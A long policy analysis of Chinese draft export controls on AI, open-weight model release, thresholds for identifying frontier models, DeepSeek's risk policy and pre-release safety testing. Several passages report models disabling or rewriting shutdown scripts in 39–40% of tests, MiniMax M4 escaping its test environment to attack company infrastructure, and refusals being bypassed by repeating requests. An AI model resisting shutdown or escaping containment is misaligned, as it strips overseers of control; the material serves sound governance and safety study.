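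The compute test is harder for outsiders to apply because it requires the number of training tokens, but in some cases the number of active parameters is almost enough to determine the result. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in total and uses about 8 billion of them to read text and 16 billion to write it, according to Dolphin Research's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). Even using the higher figure, DeepSeek would have had to train the model on more than 1,000 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, about 26 times as many as in the first hypothetical model.

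Three of the four models in the table are already public, so the draft would hardly affect them. Baidu could keep selling online access to the fourth, ERNIE 5.0, but would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

### How the draft treats open release

The announcement explicitly excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar routes. This exclusion covers every model whose weights were online before the draft appeared.

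The ministry's spokesperson said that future open-source releases of AI technology would instead qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", so that a company could in practice export as soon as it reported (即报即出). Under automatic licensing, the authority normally approves every complete application and uses the system mainly to track exports. The spokesperson qualified the promise with the word "basically" (基本), so a few releases may take longer.

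The controls would not cover online services. A developer would not need an export licence to let foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or subscription software, because the weights stay with the developer. The spokesperson also excluded "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices, which presumably refers to small, compressed versions for phones and laptops. This exclusion is more surprising, since the files do leave China.

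| Route abroad for a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already published | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Automatic licence |
| API, app, website or subscription software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Other local installation abroad | Ordinary licence |

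Oddly, these rules would restrict private copies of a model more tightly than its public release. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model with 3 trillion parameters in March, and a German bank wants to run a private copy on its own servers. The laboratory needs an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse. If they do, and the laboratory publishes the weights in June under an automatic licence, the bank can then download the same files, as can anyone else.

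A sale to one known customer therefore gets closer scrutiny than an open release to everyone, which is the reverse of how export control usually works. The open-source exemption in the Scholars' Draft has a similar effect.

As the spokesperson worded it, the automatic licence covers open-sourcing AI technology in general, which could include a restricted tool for finding software vulnerabilities or a model trained on important data. It would be strange for the ministry to require a licence for such a tool because of what it can do, then grant one automatically to anyone who wants to post it online. Officials may intend to make exceptions, in which case the word "basically" would matter. Prohibited technologies cannot be licensed at all.

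### Open weights with commercial conditions

Some models that are free to download restrict who can sell them. According to IT168's *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (2026), Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that earn more than $20 million a year from model services to negotiate separate terms, and MiniMax M3 has a similar condition. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material.

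Dolphin Research argues that this difference determines whom the draft would hurt. In its view, the 2-trillion-parameter threshold directly covers the sale of Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud, where a third party hosts the model and shares the revenue with Moonshot. DeepSeek has less to lose because it relies on its own API and on MIT-licensed releases.

The claim about Kimi K3 is open to question. The weights are already public, and Nanfengchuang concludes that the open version faces no real restriction. Amazon could download the files like anyone else, and Moonshot gives it permission to sell a service based on them. If the exclusion for public technology means what it appears to mean, such a deal moves no controlled technology out of China. Dolphin Research's worry makes more sense for anything unpublished that Moonshot hands over, such as software for running the model efficiently, or for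 a future model that a cloud company wants before its public release.

### What did DeepSeek and MiniMax clear?

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had smoothly completed registration, then open-sourced their technology and licensed it for use overseas. Some English-language coverage treated this as permission. ChinaTechNews, for instance, asked in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) what China's "new approval" for global use would change, and noted that people abroad were already using DeepSeek.

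The two companies had registered under the temporary rules. No licensing system for large models existed, and the report doesn't name the registered models or mention officials assessing them for safety. DeepSeek had released an update to V4.1-Flash on 17 October, one day after the duty began, but that may not be the model it registered.

Even so, the companies treated open release as something to register, which supports the view that a public licence counts as licensing technology for use abroad. The episode also shows that the process can take less than a week, even though the form seems unsuited to a release without a known recipient. It is weaker evidence of how officials will behave later, because both companies are prominent and the report came from state media and was meant to show that open release was still possible.

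### An end to large open releases, or a light step?

On the day of the announcement, Saillofest asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (2026) whether it meant the end of large Chinese open-source models. That evening, Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) emphasised that the rules would not cover models already published and that future open releases could get automatic licences.

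The official texts fit Caixin's reading much better. The ministry lists encouragement of open source among its reasons for the policy, and if it had wanted to discourage open release, it could have excluded it from the automatic procedure. Companies could also object before publication. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of the year, and two lawyers who joined the discussions, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of the firm Dacheng, told Yuyuan Tantian that the final version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Gradient Flow judged during the talks that Chinese open models were not about to disappear.

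The draft might even encourage some open releases. A company that wants foreign customers to run a very large model on their own machines would have to file an ordinary licence application for each private deal, and publishing the weights would be quicker. But a company that makes its money from such deals would lose much of what it has to sell by giving the model away, so it would more likely offer only an API abroad.

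Still, the pessimistic reading has some merit. A Chinese company can currently publish a large model without an export licence. Once the technology is on the restricted list, publishing it without one would be illegal, and the company would depend on the ministry continuing to grant licences automatically. The ministry could narrow that procedure by changing its export rules, and might do so after a serious incident or if Chinese models took a clear lead over American ones.

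The group affected would also grow. Models from Moonshot and Alibaba have already passed 2 trillion parameters, and if models keep getting larger, most flagship releases will soon need a licence. The spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but a fixed threshold goes out of date between revisions.

Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei are now waiting for clearer operating instructions, which will probably matter more than the thresholds. If companies applying for an automatic licence have to give only their name and the size of their model, the system will be a light registration. If they also have to submit safety test results, and officials send back applications whose results they dislike, China will have something close to a permit for open release without having debated one.

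### How far does this match the scholars' tiers?

The ministry's spokesperson described the measures as tiered and classified management, the phrase the scholars also use. Most AI technology would stay free to export, a restricted group would need a licence, and a small group could not be exported. This structure is fairly close to Chen Bing's three tiers, especially in applying export control to frontier technology, but the ministries' proposal doesn't include the security assessment that Chen would require for that tier.

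Legislators could also use the ministries' export thresholds to help fill in the levels that the Scholars' Draft leaves blank for critical foundation models. Kimi K3 would then meet the threshold for parameters. It still might not count as a critical foundation model, because the Scholars' Draft may require a model to meet every threshold, whereas the ministries would require only one.

The registration duty also avoids the late designation that weakens the Scholars' Draft. A company has to register a release before uploading it, so officials learn of the release while someone could still stop it. However, the form covers recipients and prices, not what the model can do.

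The main difference is that the export draft regulates the act of exporting a technology, not the technology itself, as Yuyuan Tantian explains. The Model Law would require a permit even for a listed model that never left the laboratory. The export draft would let a company train a model of any size, even a dangerous one, and supply it to every business in China without informing the commerce ministry.

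The official reasons combine the two aims that are hard to separate in Chen's scheme. The spokesperson spoke of preventing loss of control and the misuse of malicious code by "non-state actors". Global Times quoted Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, who wanted to stop others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge Chinese technology. The entries on hacking fit the first aim, while the three tests for large models fit the second better, because size and rank indicate a model's value more directly than its potential for harm.

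The purpose also shows in which countries the draft favours. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China promotes, would get easier access to controlled technology for joint projects. This provision treats countries differently, even though Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's objective standards with an American approach that sorts countries by how far Washington trusts them. If the rule were aimed purely at dangerous models, there would be little reason to distinguish between countries, since a leaked file is equally dangerous whichever country it leaks from.

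Releasing open weights is nearly the same as exporting them in practice. A developer who uploads a model to an American site such as Hugging Face clearly sends it abroad. Uploading it to a Chinese site that foreigners can visit is arguably also an export, but the developer could claim to have published it domestically. The model would then be in the public domain and outside the controls, so the developer could copy it to Hugging Face. The ministry could close this gap by treating any public upload as an export, which would in effect turn the export rule into a rule on release.

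## How should a frontier model be identified?

Legislators need to measure models both to let developers know, early and cheaply, whether they have any special duties and to decide whether a particular model is safe to publish. Training compute is the most practical measure for the first purpose, and parameter count is a useful addition. The second purpose requires tests of what the model can do, because two models of the same size can differ enormously in how dangerous they are.

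| Measure | When the developer knows it | Who else can check it | How it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training starts | An inspector with access to the computing records | Better methods reach the same ability with less compute |
| Parameter count | Before training starts | Anyone who has the weights | Small new models catch up with large old ones |
| Public ranking | After outsiders have used the model | Anyone, if the rule names the ranking | Updates itself, but shows only relative position |
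| Number of users | After launch | The host of a service; nobody, for private copies | Changes daily |
| Tests of dangerous capability | Late in training | Specialists with full access to the model | The danger stays the same, but tests become too easy |
| Field of use | When someone puts the model to work | The user's own regulator | Slowly |

### Compute and parameters

Developers have to budget for training compute, so they know long before the upload whether a model will cross a line. An inspector can also calculate the figure in a second way. Instead of multiplying parameters by tokens, the inspector multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the running time. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of top speed for 100 days, perform

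10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

They would need about 290 days to reach the 10^26 FLOP in the ministries' export draft. If the two calculations give very different answers, the developer needs to explain why. Outsiders usually don't have the records to do either calculation.

A rule also has to specify which computation counts toward the total. Developers abandon some training runs, use other models to generate training data, and have a model produce millions of practice answers during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The approximation 6 × N × D leaves out all of these, so two honest companies could report quite different totals for similar models.

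A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated fairly quickly. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator that did not update the threshold would then exempt models as capable as those it once covered.

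Parameter count is easier to check, since anyone can count the numbers in a published file. But it mostly reflects how much hardware a model needs, which makes it a strange measure of misuse risk, because the largest models are the hardest for a criminal to run. A company could also easily avoid a 2-trillion-parameter threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and training it for longer.

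### Gaining ability without crossing the line

Developers and users can make a model more capable in at least three ways that require little or no additional training compute. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is a well-documented example of all three, although the measured gains were in mathematics, not in dangerous capabilities.

The first is further training. DeepSeek trained R1 on top of an existing model, V3-Base, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. By DeepSeek's own figures, the additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 had needed. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard school mathematics contest, compared with 39.2% for V3. A rule that counted only the new training would have put R1 far below almost any threshold. Including the base model's compute would correct that omission, but R1's total would still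 be only about 5% higher than V3's, even though R1 solved about twice as many of the problems.

Distillation passes ability from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" by training the student on the teacher's answers. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then scored 72.6% in the same contest. A model of that size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47%. The student's own training took little compute because the compute-intensive work had already gone into the teacher.

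A regulator could add the teacher model's compute to the student's if the same company owned both. But teachers' answers also circulate on the web. The Stanford report notes that DeepSeek's base model may have learned indirectly from other companies' models this way, and nobody can calculate how much compute to add for that.

The third way needs no training. A user can let a model reason for longer, or ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. An experimental version of R1 scored 71% when it answered each problem once and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers, using the same weights. The developer of a hosted model can limit this extra computation, but after an open release each user decides how much to use. Testers therefore need to give an open model plenty of computation, or they will underestimate what a determined user can get from it.

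### Rankings and fields of use

A public ranking reflects gains from all three methods because it measures results. But most rankings measure general usefulness, and a mediocre general model can still be very good at one dangerous task. Outsiders must also use a model before it can be ranked, so a regulator who must decide before the upload would have to rely on the developer's own test scores. Companies currently try to score as well as they can, but if a high rank brought legal duties, some would have a reason to submit a weaker version.

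Field of use is more helpful after a release than before it. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, sort the risks of language models into high, medium and low. Their method gives a case a score of up to 9 for damage (Da), reproducibility (R), exploitability (E), affected users (A) and discoverability (Di), then combines them:

impact = 0.6 × Da + 0.4 × A
likelihood = 0.4 × R + 0.4 × E + 0.2 × Di

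In a worked example of the grading method, a search engine's chatbot answered 500 questions about common prescription drugs. Experts judged that 22% of the answers could lead to serious harm or death. The case scores 9 for both damage and affected users, so its impact is 9. Its likelihood is 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2, and it is graded high-risk. The same chatbot would score much lower if it were writing bedtime stories, so the grade depends on how the model is used and can't be assigned to the model's weights.

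The method is also a poor fit for the most dangerous open models. The researchers say they stop at three grades because language models still run in controlled environments, where their effects are fairly predictable, but nobody controls the environment in which a downloaded model runs. They also leave catastrophic risks to special assessment by experts.

The official *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance, has no legal force. It grades risk in five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to a system's level of intelligence, the setting in which people use it and the scale of its use. Before an open release, a developer would know only the level of intelligence. The main open-source risks the framework lists are that flaws in a published foundation model spread to the products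 built on it, and that criminals can adapt open models for harmful purposes. It sets no level above which a developer must keep weights closed.

### Red lines and warning levels

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for developers by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, starts from the harm a model could make possible. It uses "red lines" for risks that developers should not accept. The first version, published in July 2025, added lower "yellow lines" as early warnings. Developers could release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the two lines would need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crossed the red line, developers should suspend its deployment or even its development.

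According to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), Version 2.0 has five red lines in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Developers assess each risk by the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that would enable the harm.

For the virology model, the capability is real help in making a virus spread more easily, and the threat source would be someone with harmful intent and some laboratory skill. If the developer kept the model on its own servers and gave access only to a few vetted scientists, the environment would make it hard for such a person to use, and the model might stay below the red line. If the developer published the weights, it would have to assume that such a person could get them and run them without being monitored. For open weights, the environment and threat source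 are nearly always at their worst, so whether a model crosses the red line depends almost entirely on its capability.

Huang Li's negative list also fits best here, because its categories of weapons and system vulnerabilities describe harms that testers can look for. Red lines based on harm go out of date more slowly than the tests for them. Once every new model gets full marks on a set of questions, testers can no longer use it to distinguish a model that is only as helpful as a textbook from one that gives dangerous assistance, so specialists have to write harder questions.

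Verification is the main weakness. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The report gave no details of the evaluation's scope or timing, so nobody outside the company could learn anything from it. DeepSeek had become more open by November 2026. It commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November, according to Cheng Qian (程茜, 2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

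ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards, compared with 12% when filters were active. People who download the weights don't get the filters, so the 40% rate is the relevant one for open release, and an evaluation of the hosted chatbot alone would have missed most of the problem.

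### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. Guancha found that the file had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, though users had saved copies. The policy's status is therefore uncertain. DeepSeek reaffirmed that it would keep publishing weights and that it did not consider openness itself a risk, but it would no longer automatically release its best models openly.

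DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights, so approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. For both channels, it tests models in the same four areas as the Concordia framework. Zhao Pengchao (赵鹏超, 2026) writes in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the testers ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to is a different case from one that does so readily. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the testers repeat the evaluation with the service's safeguards switched off.

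For each risk area, the company then compares the candidate with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, ignoring overall rankings.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without service safeguards, and approval by the ethics committee |
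| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

At L2, staff must prefer safeguards that still work after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and must consider releasing the model in stages. DeepSeek's flagship models would probably reach L2 in at least one area, because they compete with Moonshot's and Alibaba's to be the strongest open model. If a model were L1 for chemical and biological risks but L3 for cyberattacks, the L3 requirements would determine whether DeepSeek could publish it.

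If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If it releases the model, it must use the accompanying documentation to confirm that the assessment took place, summarise the results and explain the decision.

This system is much more precise than any of the scholars' proposals, but outsiders would find it hard to check. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same L3 model's margin was large enough. DeepSeek requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that release them, but its ethics committee of at least seven members includes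 people from the product and operations teams, who have an interest in a launch.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

DeepSeek's comparison with downloadable models depends on marginal risk, which Fu, Jia and Peng call incremental risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

By this measure, a fairly dangerous model can be safe to publish if criminals can already download a better one, because withholding it would deprive honest users while barely hindering criminals. This reasoning is also common outside China. METR (2025), an American AI evaluation group, hosts on its website a company safety framework from August 2025 that requires protecting unreleased weights from theft only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market.

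As with Huang's list, small increases can add up. Suppose that amateurs manage a dangerous laboratory procedure 2% of the time without AI, and that regulators accept any release that raises this rate by no more than 3 percentage points. The first model raises it to 5%, the second to 8%, and the tenth to 32%. Every release passes the test, but together they raise the rate by 30 points, which no regulator would have accepted from a single release. Competition makes this worse because two companies about to publish equally capable models can each argue that their own adds nothing, since the other's will be available anyway.

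DeepSeek's tiers partly avoid this problem. An L1 model can't raise the baseline, because it is weaker than something people can already download. An L2 model can raise it, but must first go through a red-line analysis, and the red lines don't move when a competitor releases a model. Cheng Qian reports that staff must also record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution a model makes to risk. That record could reveal the gradual rise from 2% to 32% if the company always measures from the same starting point.

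DeepSeek's thresholds still depend on what other companies release. If a careless competitor published a model with strong hacking skills, a DeepSeek model that was slightly worse at hacking would fall to L1 and need only the usual assessment. A new closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic could also move a DeepSeek candidate from L3 to L2, even if the candidate's capabilities hadn't changed. The effect of closed models is harder to justify, since criminals can't use them as freely as models they can download.

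### MiniMax's two versions of M4

MiniMax dealt with the problem by restricting some capabilities in the public version of M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model launched in early December 2026. In testing and training, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It also found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and combined vulnerabilities to escape its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax said it would provide the restricted capabilities to a limited number of approved research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

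Alibaba and Tencent have also announced that they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models, Guancha reported. This keeps most of a model's usefulness available to everyone, but hospitals, small companies and foreign security teams lose a tool for finding and fixing flaws. MiniMax's decision to admit only Chinese institutions suits both the aim of preventing misuse and that of keeping an advantage at home.

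The case shows the limits of counting parameters. If MiniMax made the public version by training the full one further, both have 2.7 trillion parameters and nearly the same training compute. Both would exceed the government's proposed export threshold, although MiniMax considers only one fit for the public. Only testing can distinguish them, and the testers would also have to try training the missing skills back in.

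### Combining a trigger with an assessment

A legal duty to test only those models that prove dangerous would be circular, because a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the duty applied. DeepSeek can test every model before release because it publishes only a few each year, but volunteers who post small variations on Qwen can't. Most of the volunteers' models pose no new danger.

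Compute and parameters avoid this problem. A developer could check both before training and know whether it had to prepare for an assessment. Numerical thresholds will misclassify some models, but this does little harm if crossing a threshold leads only to a test, and far more if it leads to a ban. That is a good reason to use thresholds to trigger an assessment rather than to decide the outcome. The Scholars' Draft would use its levels for critical foundation models in roughly this way, though the levels are still blank.

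A trigger based on size alone would still miss the virology model. Lawmakers could close much of that gap by adding a short list of sensitive training data, such as unpublished genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. The ministries' export draft already has data rules, but they protect China's important data and don't single out data that makes a model dangerous. A data trigger would be harder to verify than a compute threshold. DeepSeek scored zero in the Stanford report for disclosing how it acquires training data, so regulators would need access to the developer's records. When an existing model is trained further, the trigger could be a large gain in a listed skill, or new data from the sensitive list, instead of the amount of compute used.

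The assessment could then use red lines to decide whether the developer may publish, and lower warning levels to decide how much testing a model needs. A model far below the warning level would need only a quick set of tests, while one close to it would need specialists, ample run-time compute and attempts to remove its safeguards. The assessment would still consider marginal risk, because withholding a model makes little sense when the same help is already freely available. But regulators should measure that risk against a fixed baseline as well as the latest downloadable model.

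Under this system, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the previous section would exceed the parameter threshold, and its developer could publish it if the tests found nothing serious. The virology model would need assessment because of its training data, and would fail. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text would need no assessment. Field of use would matter later, when a hospital or power company deployed one of the published models.

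The main argument against combining the measures is that developers would keep their models just below the compute threshold, and that a capable model trained on ordinary data could go unidentified. Random tests of smaller models would catch some of these. Regulators would also need to lower the threshold as training methods improved, and a public ranking could help them decide when. If a model below the threshold entered the world's top ten, they would know the threshold was too high.

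## Would control before release work, and is it needed now?

A check before release could work for the few companies that train China's largest models, but it would do little about the many people who modify those models afterwards. The need for such a check grew during 2026, as Chinese open models reached the hacking skill that only closed American models had shown a few months earlier. A strict licence, which would let officials refuse a release, is harder to justify because its benefits depend on facts that nobody has measured well.

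The main reason to act before a model's weights are uploaded is that nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The developer also can't apply a hosted service's filters, monitoring and account bans to those copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer loses these options permanently on release.

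The weights do keep the model's training to refuse certain requests, but AISI notes that users can often undo this easily. They may not even need to, since the institute's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the task a few times. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one answer in 22 attempts is

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

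A hosted service might notice someone asking for the same dangerous thing 22 times. Nobody is watching a private copy.

### A DeepSeek model with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured how much protection a hosted service adds. DeepSeek commissioned the study and agreed the fee in advance, but Concordia designed the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia ran the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with its predecessor, two other Chinese open models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

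The model was less capable of causing harm than the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might make certain sensitive laboratory work easier to understand. Its knowledge of chemistry was substantial but not the strongest in the group.

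Its safeguards were weaker than these results might suggest. When testers kept adapting their prompts to get around its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance to such attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open models.

Concordia AI concludes that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities does not necessarily carry less risk in use. This is useful advice for a hospital or software company that downloads the model, because it can install its own filters. A criminal won't, so a regulator deciding whether to allow the release should give more weight to what the model can do than to how well it refuses harmful requests. The test without guardrails probably also understates the risk, because Concordia used DeepSeek's API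 and did not retrain the model, which anyone with the weights could do.

### The US–UK test of Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, four days before the upload, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two main tests. In the first, models had to turn 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser into working attacks. In the second, a model had to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

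| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Score for developing attacks from known flaws | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that gave the most serious kind of control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the simulated network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best models |

The American average in the first row comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They didn't need to do this for K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

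K3 was well behind the best American models, which were closed, but clearly better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the first test and reached step 11 on the second. K3's release therefore gave the public a more capable hacking tool than any it could already download.

The single complete takeover is hard to interpret because one success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They call the assessment preliminary and base their overall estimate of K3's ability on the first test alone.

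### Objections to a check before release

The usual objection is the expense and delay. A safety team and a few weeks' wait mean little to Alibaba, but they could end a volunteer project. Checking every model would also be impractical, since one team spending a week on each of the 170,000 models built on Qwen would need more than 3,200 years. A compute or parameter threshold would avoid most of these problems by exempting small developers. Companies above the threshold could often fit a check into their own schedules, as the eleven days between K3's launch and upload suggest. But AISI and CAISI already had their tests ready and looked only at hacking. A full assessment would take longer, and a start-up that depends on one flagship model for its income could lose customers to a rival while it waited.

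The model people use may also differ from the one the regulator assessed. Someone can remove its refusals, train it on new data or connect it to better tools within days of the release. A regulator can allow for some of this by having testers attack and retrain the model. It can also favour safeguards that are harder to remove. For example, Moonshot took hacking-related material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, before publishing its weights. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne as *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the curbs.

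This reduction was small, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Someone with hacking data could also try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. No check on an original model can guarantee that every later version is safe, so the best a regulator can do is make sure there is little dangerous ability to recover.

A company might avoid a Chinese check by publishing through a subsidiary in Singapore or on an American site. The choice of site matters little if the law applies to the developer's decision to publish, wherever the files are hosted. Officials can also control publication through a subsidiary if the model was trained in China, because sending the weights abroad is an export, which the company must now register if the technology is on the October list. A company that moves its researchers abroad and trains the model there is much harder to control. Manus had moved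 its headquarters and core staff, and Beijing still got its sale cancelled, but a government can't do that routinely without scaring off founders and investors. Companies would have much more reason to leave over a licence that officials often refuse than over a check that takes two weeks.

A ban also achieves little if people can download an equally good model elsewhere. In a paper on AI and security, Rescorla (2026) argues that existing models are already capable enough to help attackers, and that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. This is a strong reason not to restrict models that trail the best open ones, but it is much weaker for the leading models, because they are Chinese. GLM-5.2 led in June and K3 in July. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis by Barry for Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 first. China is therefore the only country whose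 rules could slow improvement in the models anyone can download. It would lose much of that influence if an American or European laboratory began to publish models of the same quality.

The remaining objection is that regulators can't test well enough, but China has capable testers outside government. Besides Concordia, there is Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October it ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash without funding or special access from the company. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), another Reuters report, published by AsiaOne, calls it unusual for a Chinese group to publicly assess a domestic model in this way. A regulator could accredit groups like these rather than build a large laboratory. It would have to protect them from companies, which have much more reason to pressure a tester whose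 findings can block a release.

Money and staff won't solve every testing problem. Fangcun found that V4.1-Flash disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was near, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly said to allow shutdown. Concordia's figure for V4 Pro without guardrails was similar, at 40%. In both studies the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so they might behave better or worse in ordinary use. This affects capability tests less, since a model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can. A failure is less informative, because better prompting or more computing time might have led to success. AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimated open models for this reason.

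Even the format of a test can distort the result. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence*, criticize a popular benchmark for using different prompts for different models and marking open models down for small deviations in answer format. On a safety test, the same fault would make an open model look less dangerous than it is.

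### Is strict control premature?

In August 2026, Graham Webster asked in Tech Policy Press why Beijing had not restricted open releases. Webster wrote two months before the export draft, when companies did not yet have to register anything, but the analysis is still the fullest account of why officials might prefer to wait.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a crackdown. People in China must pass several layers of identity checks to reach a large audience online, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese systems are a more likely trigger. But those systems were already vulnerable to states such as the US, and a new model helps only attackers with the skill, money and motive to use it. Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software, but a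 skilled team with enormous computing resources had been using the model.

The cost of hardware deters attackers less than it seems to, because they can rent access to a model instead. AISI calculated that one long attempt on its simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A developer could close an attacker's account on its own service, but once the weights are public, other companies can host the same model. AISI ran the open models without using the developers' services.

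Webster thinks officials could also change their minds if it were demonstrated that AI had helped someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. They might still decide that filtering training data and teaching models to refuse was enough. Filtering is better for open-weight models because refusals are easy to remove.

Webster's last explanation is that China benefits from being behind the United States. People in Silicon Valley usually estimated that the best Chinese open models were about six months behind the best American ones. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced AI proved dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans would probably find out first, and Beijing could then stop the next release or require specific safeguards.

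This argument is sound on capabilities, but the warning time has been short. AISI measured a gap in hacking ability of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. The gap had broadly held, but the models anyone could download had become much better at hacking.

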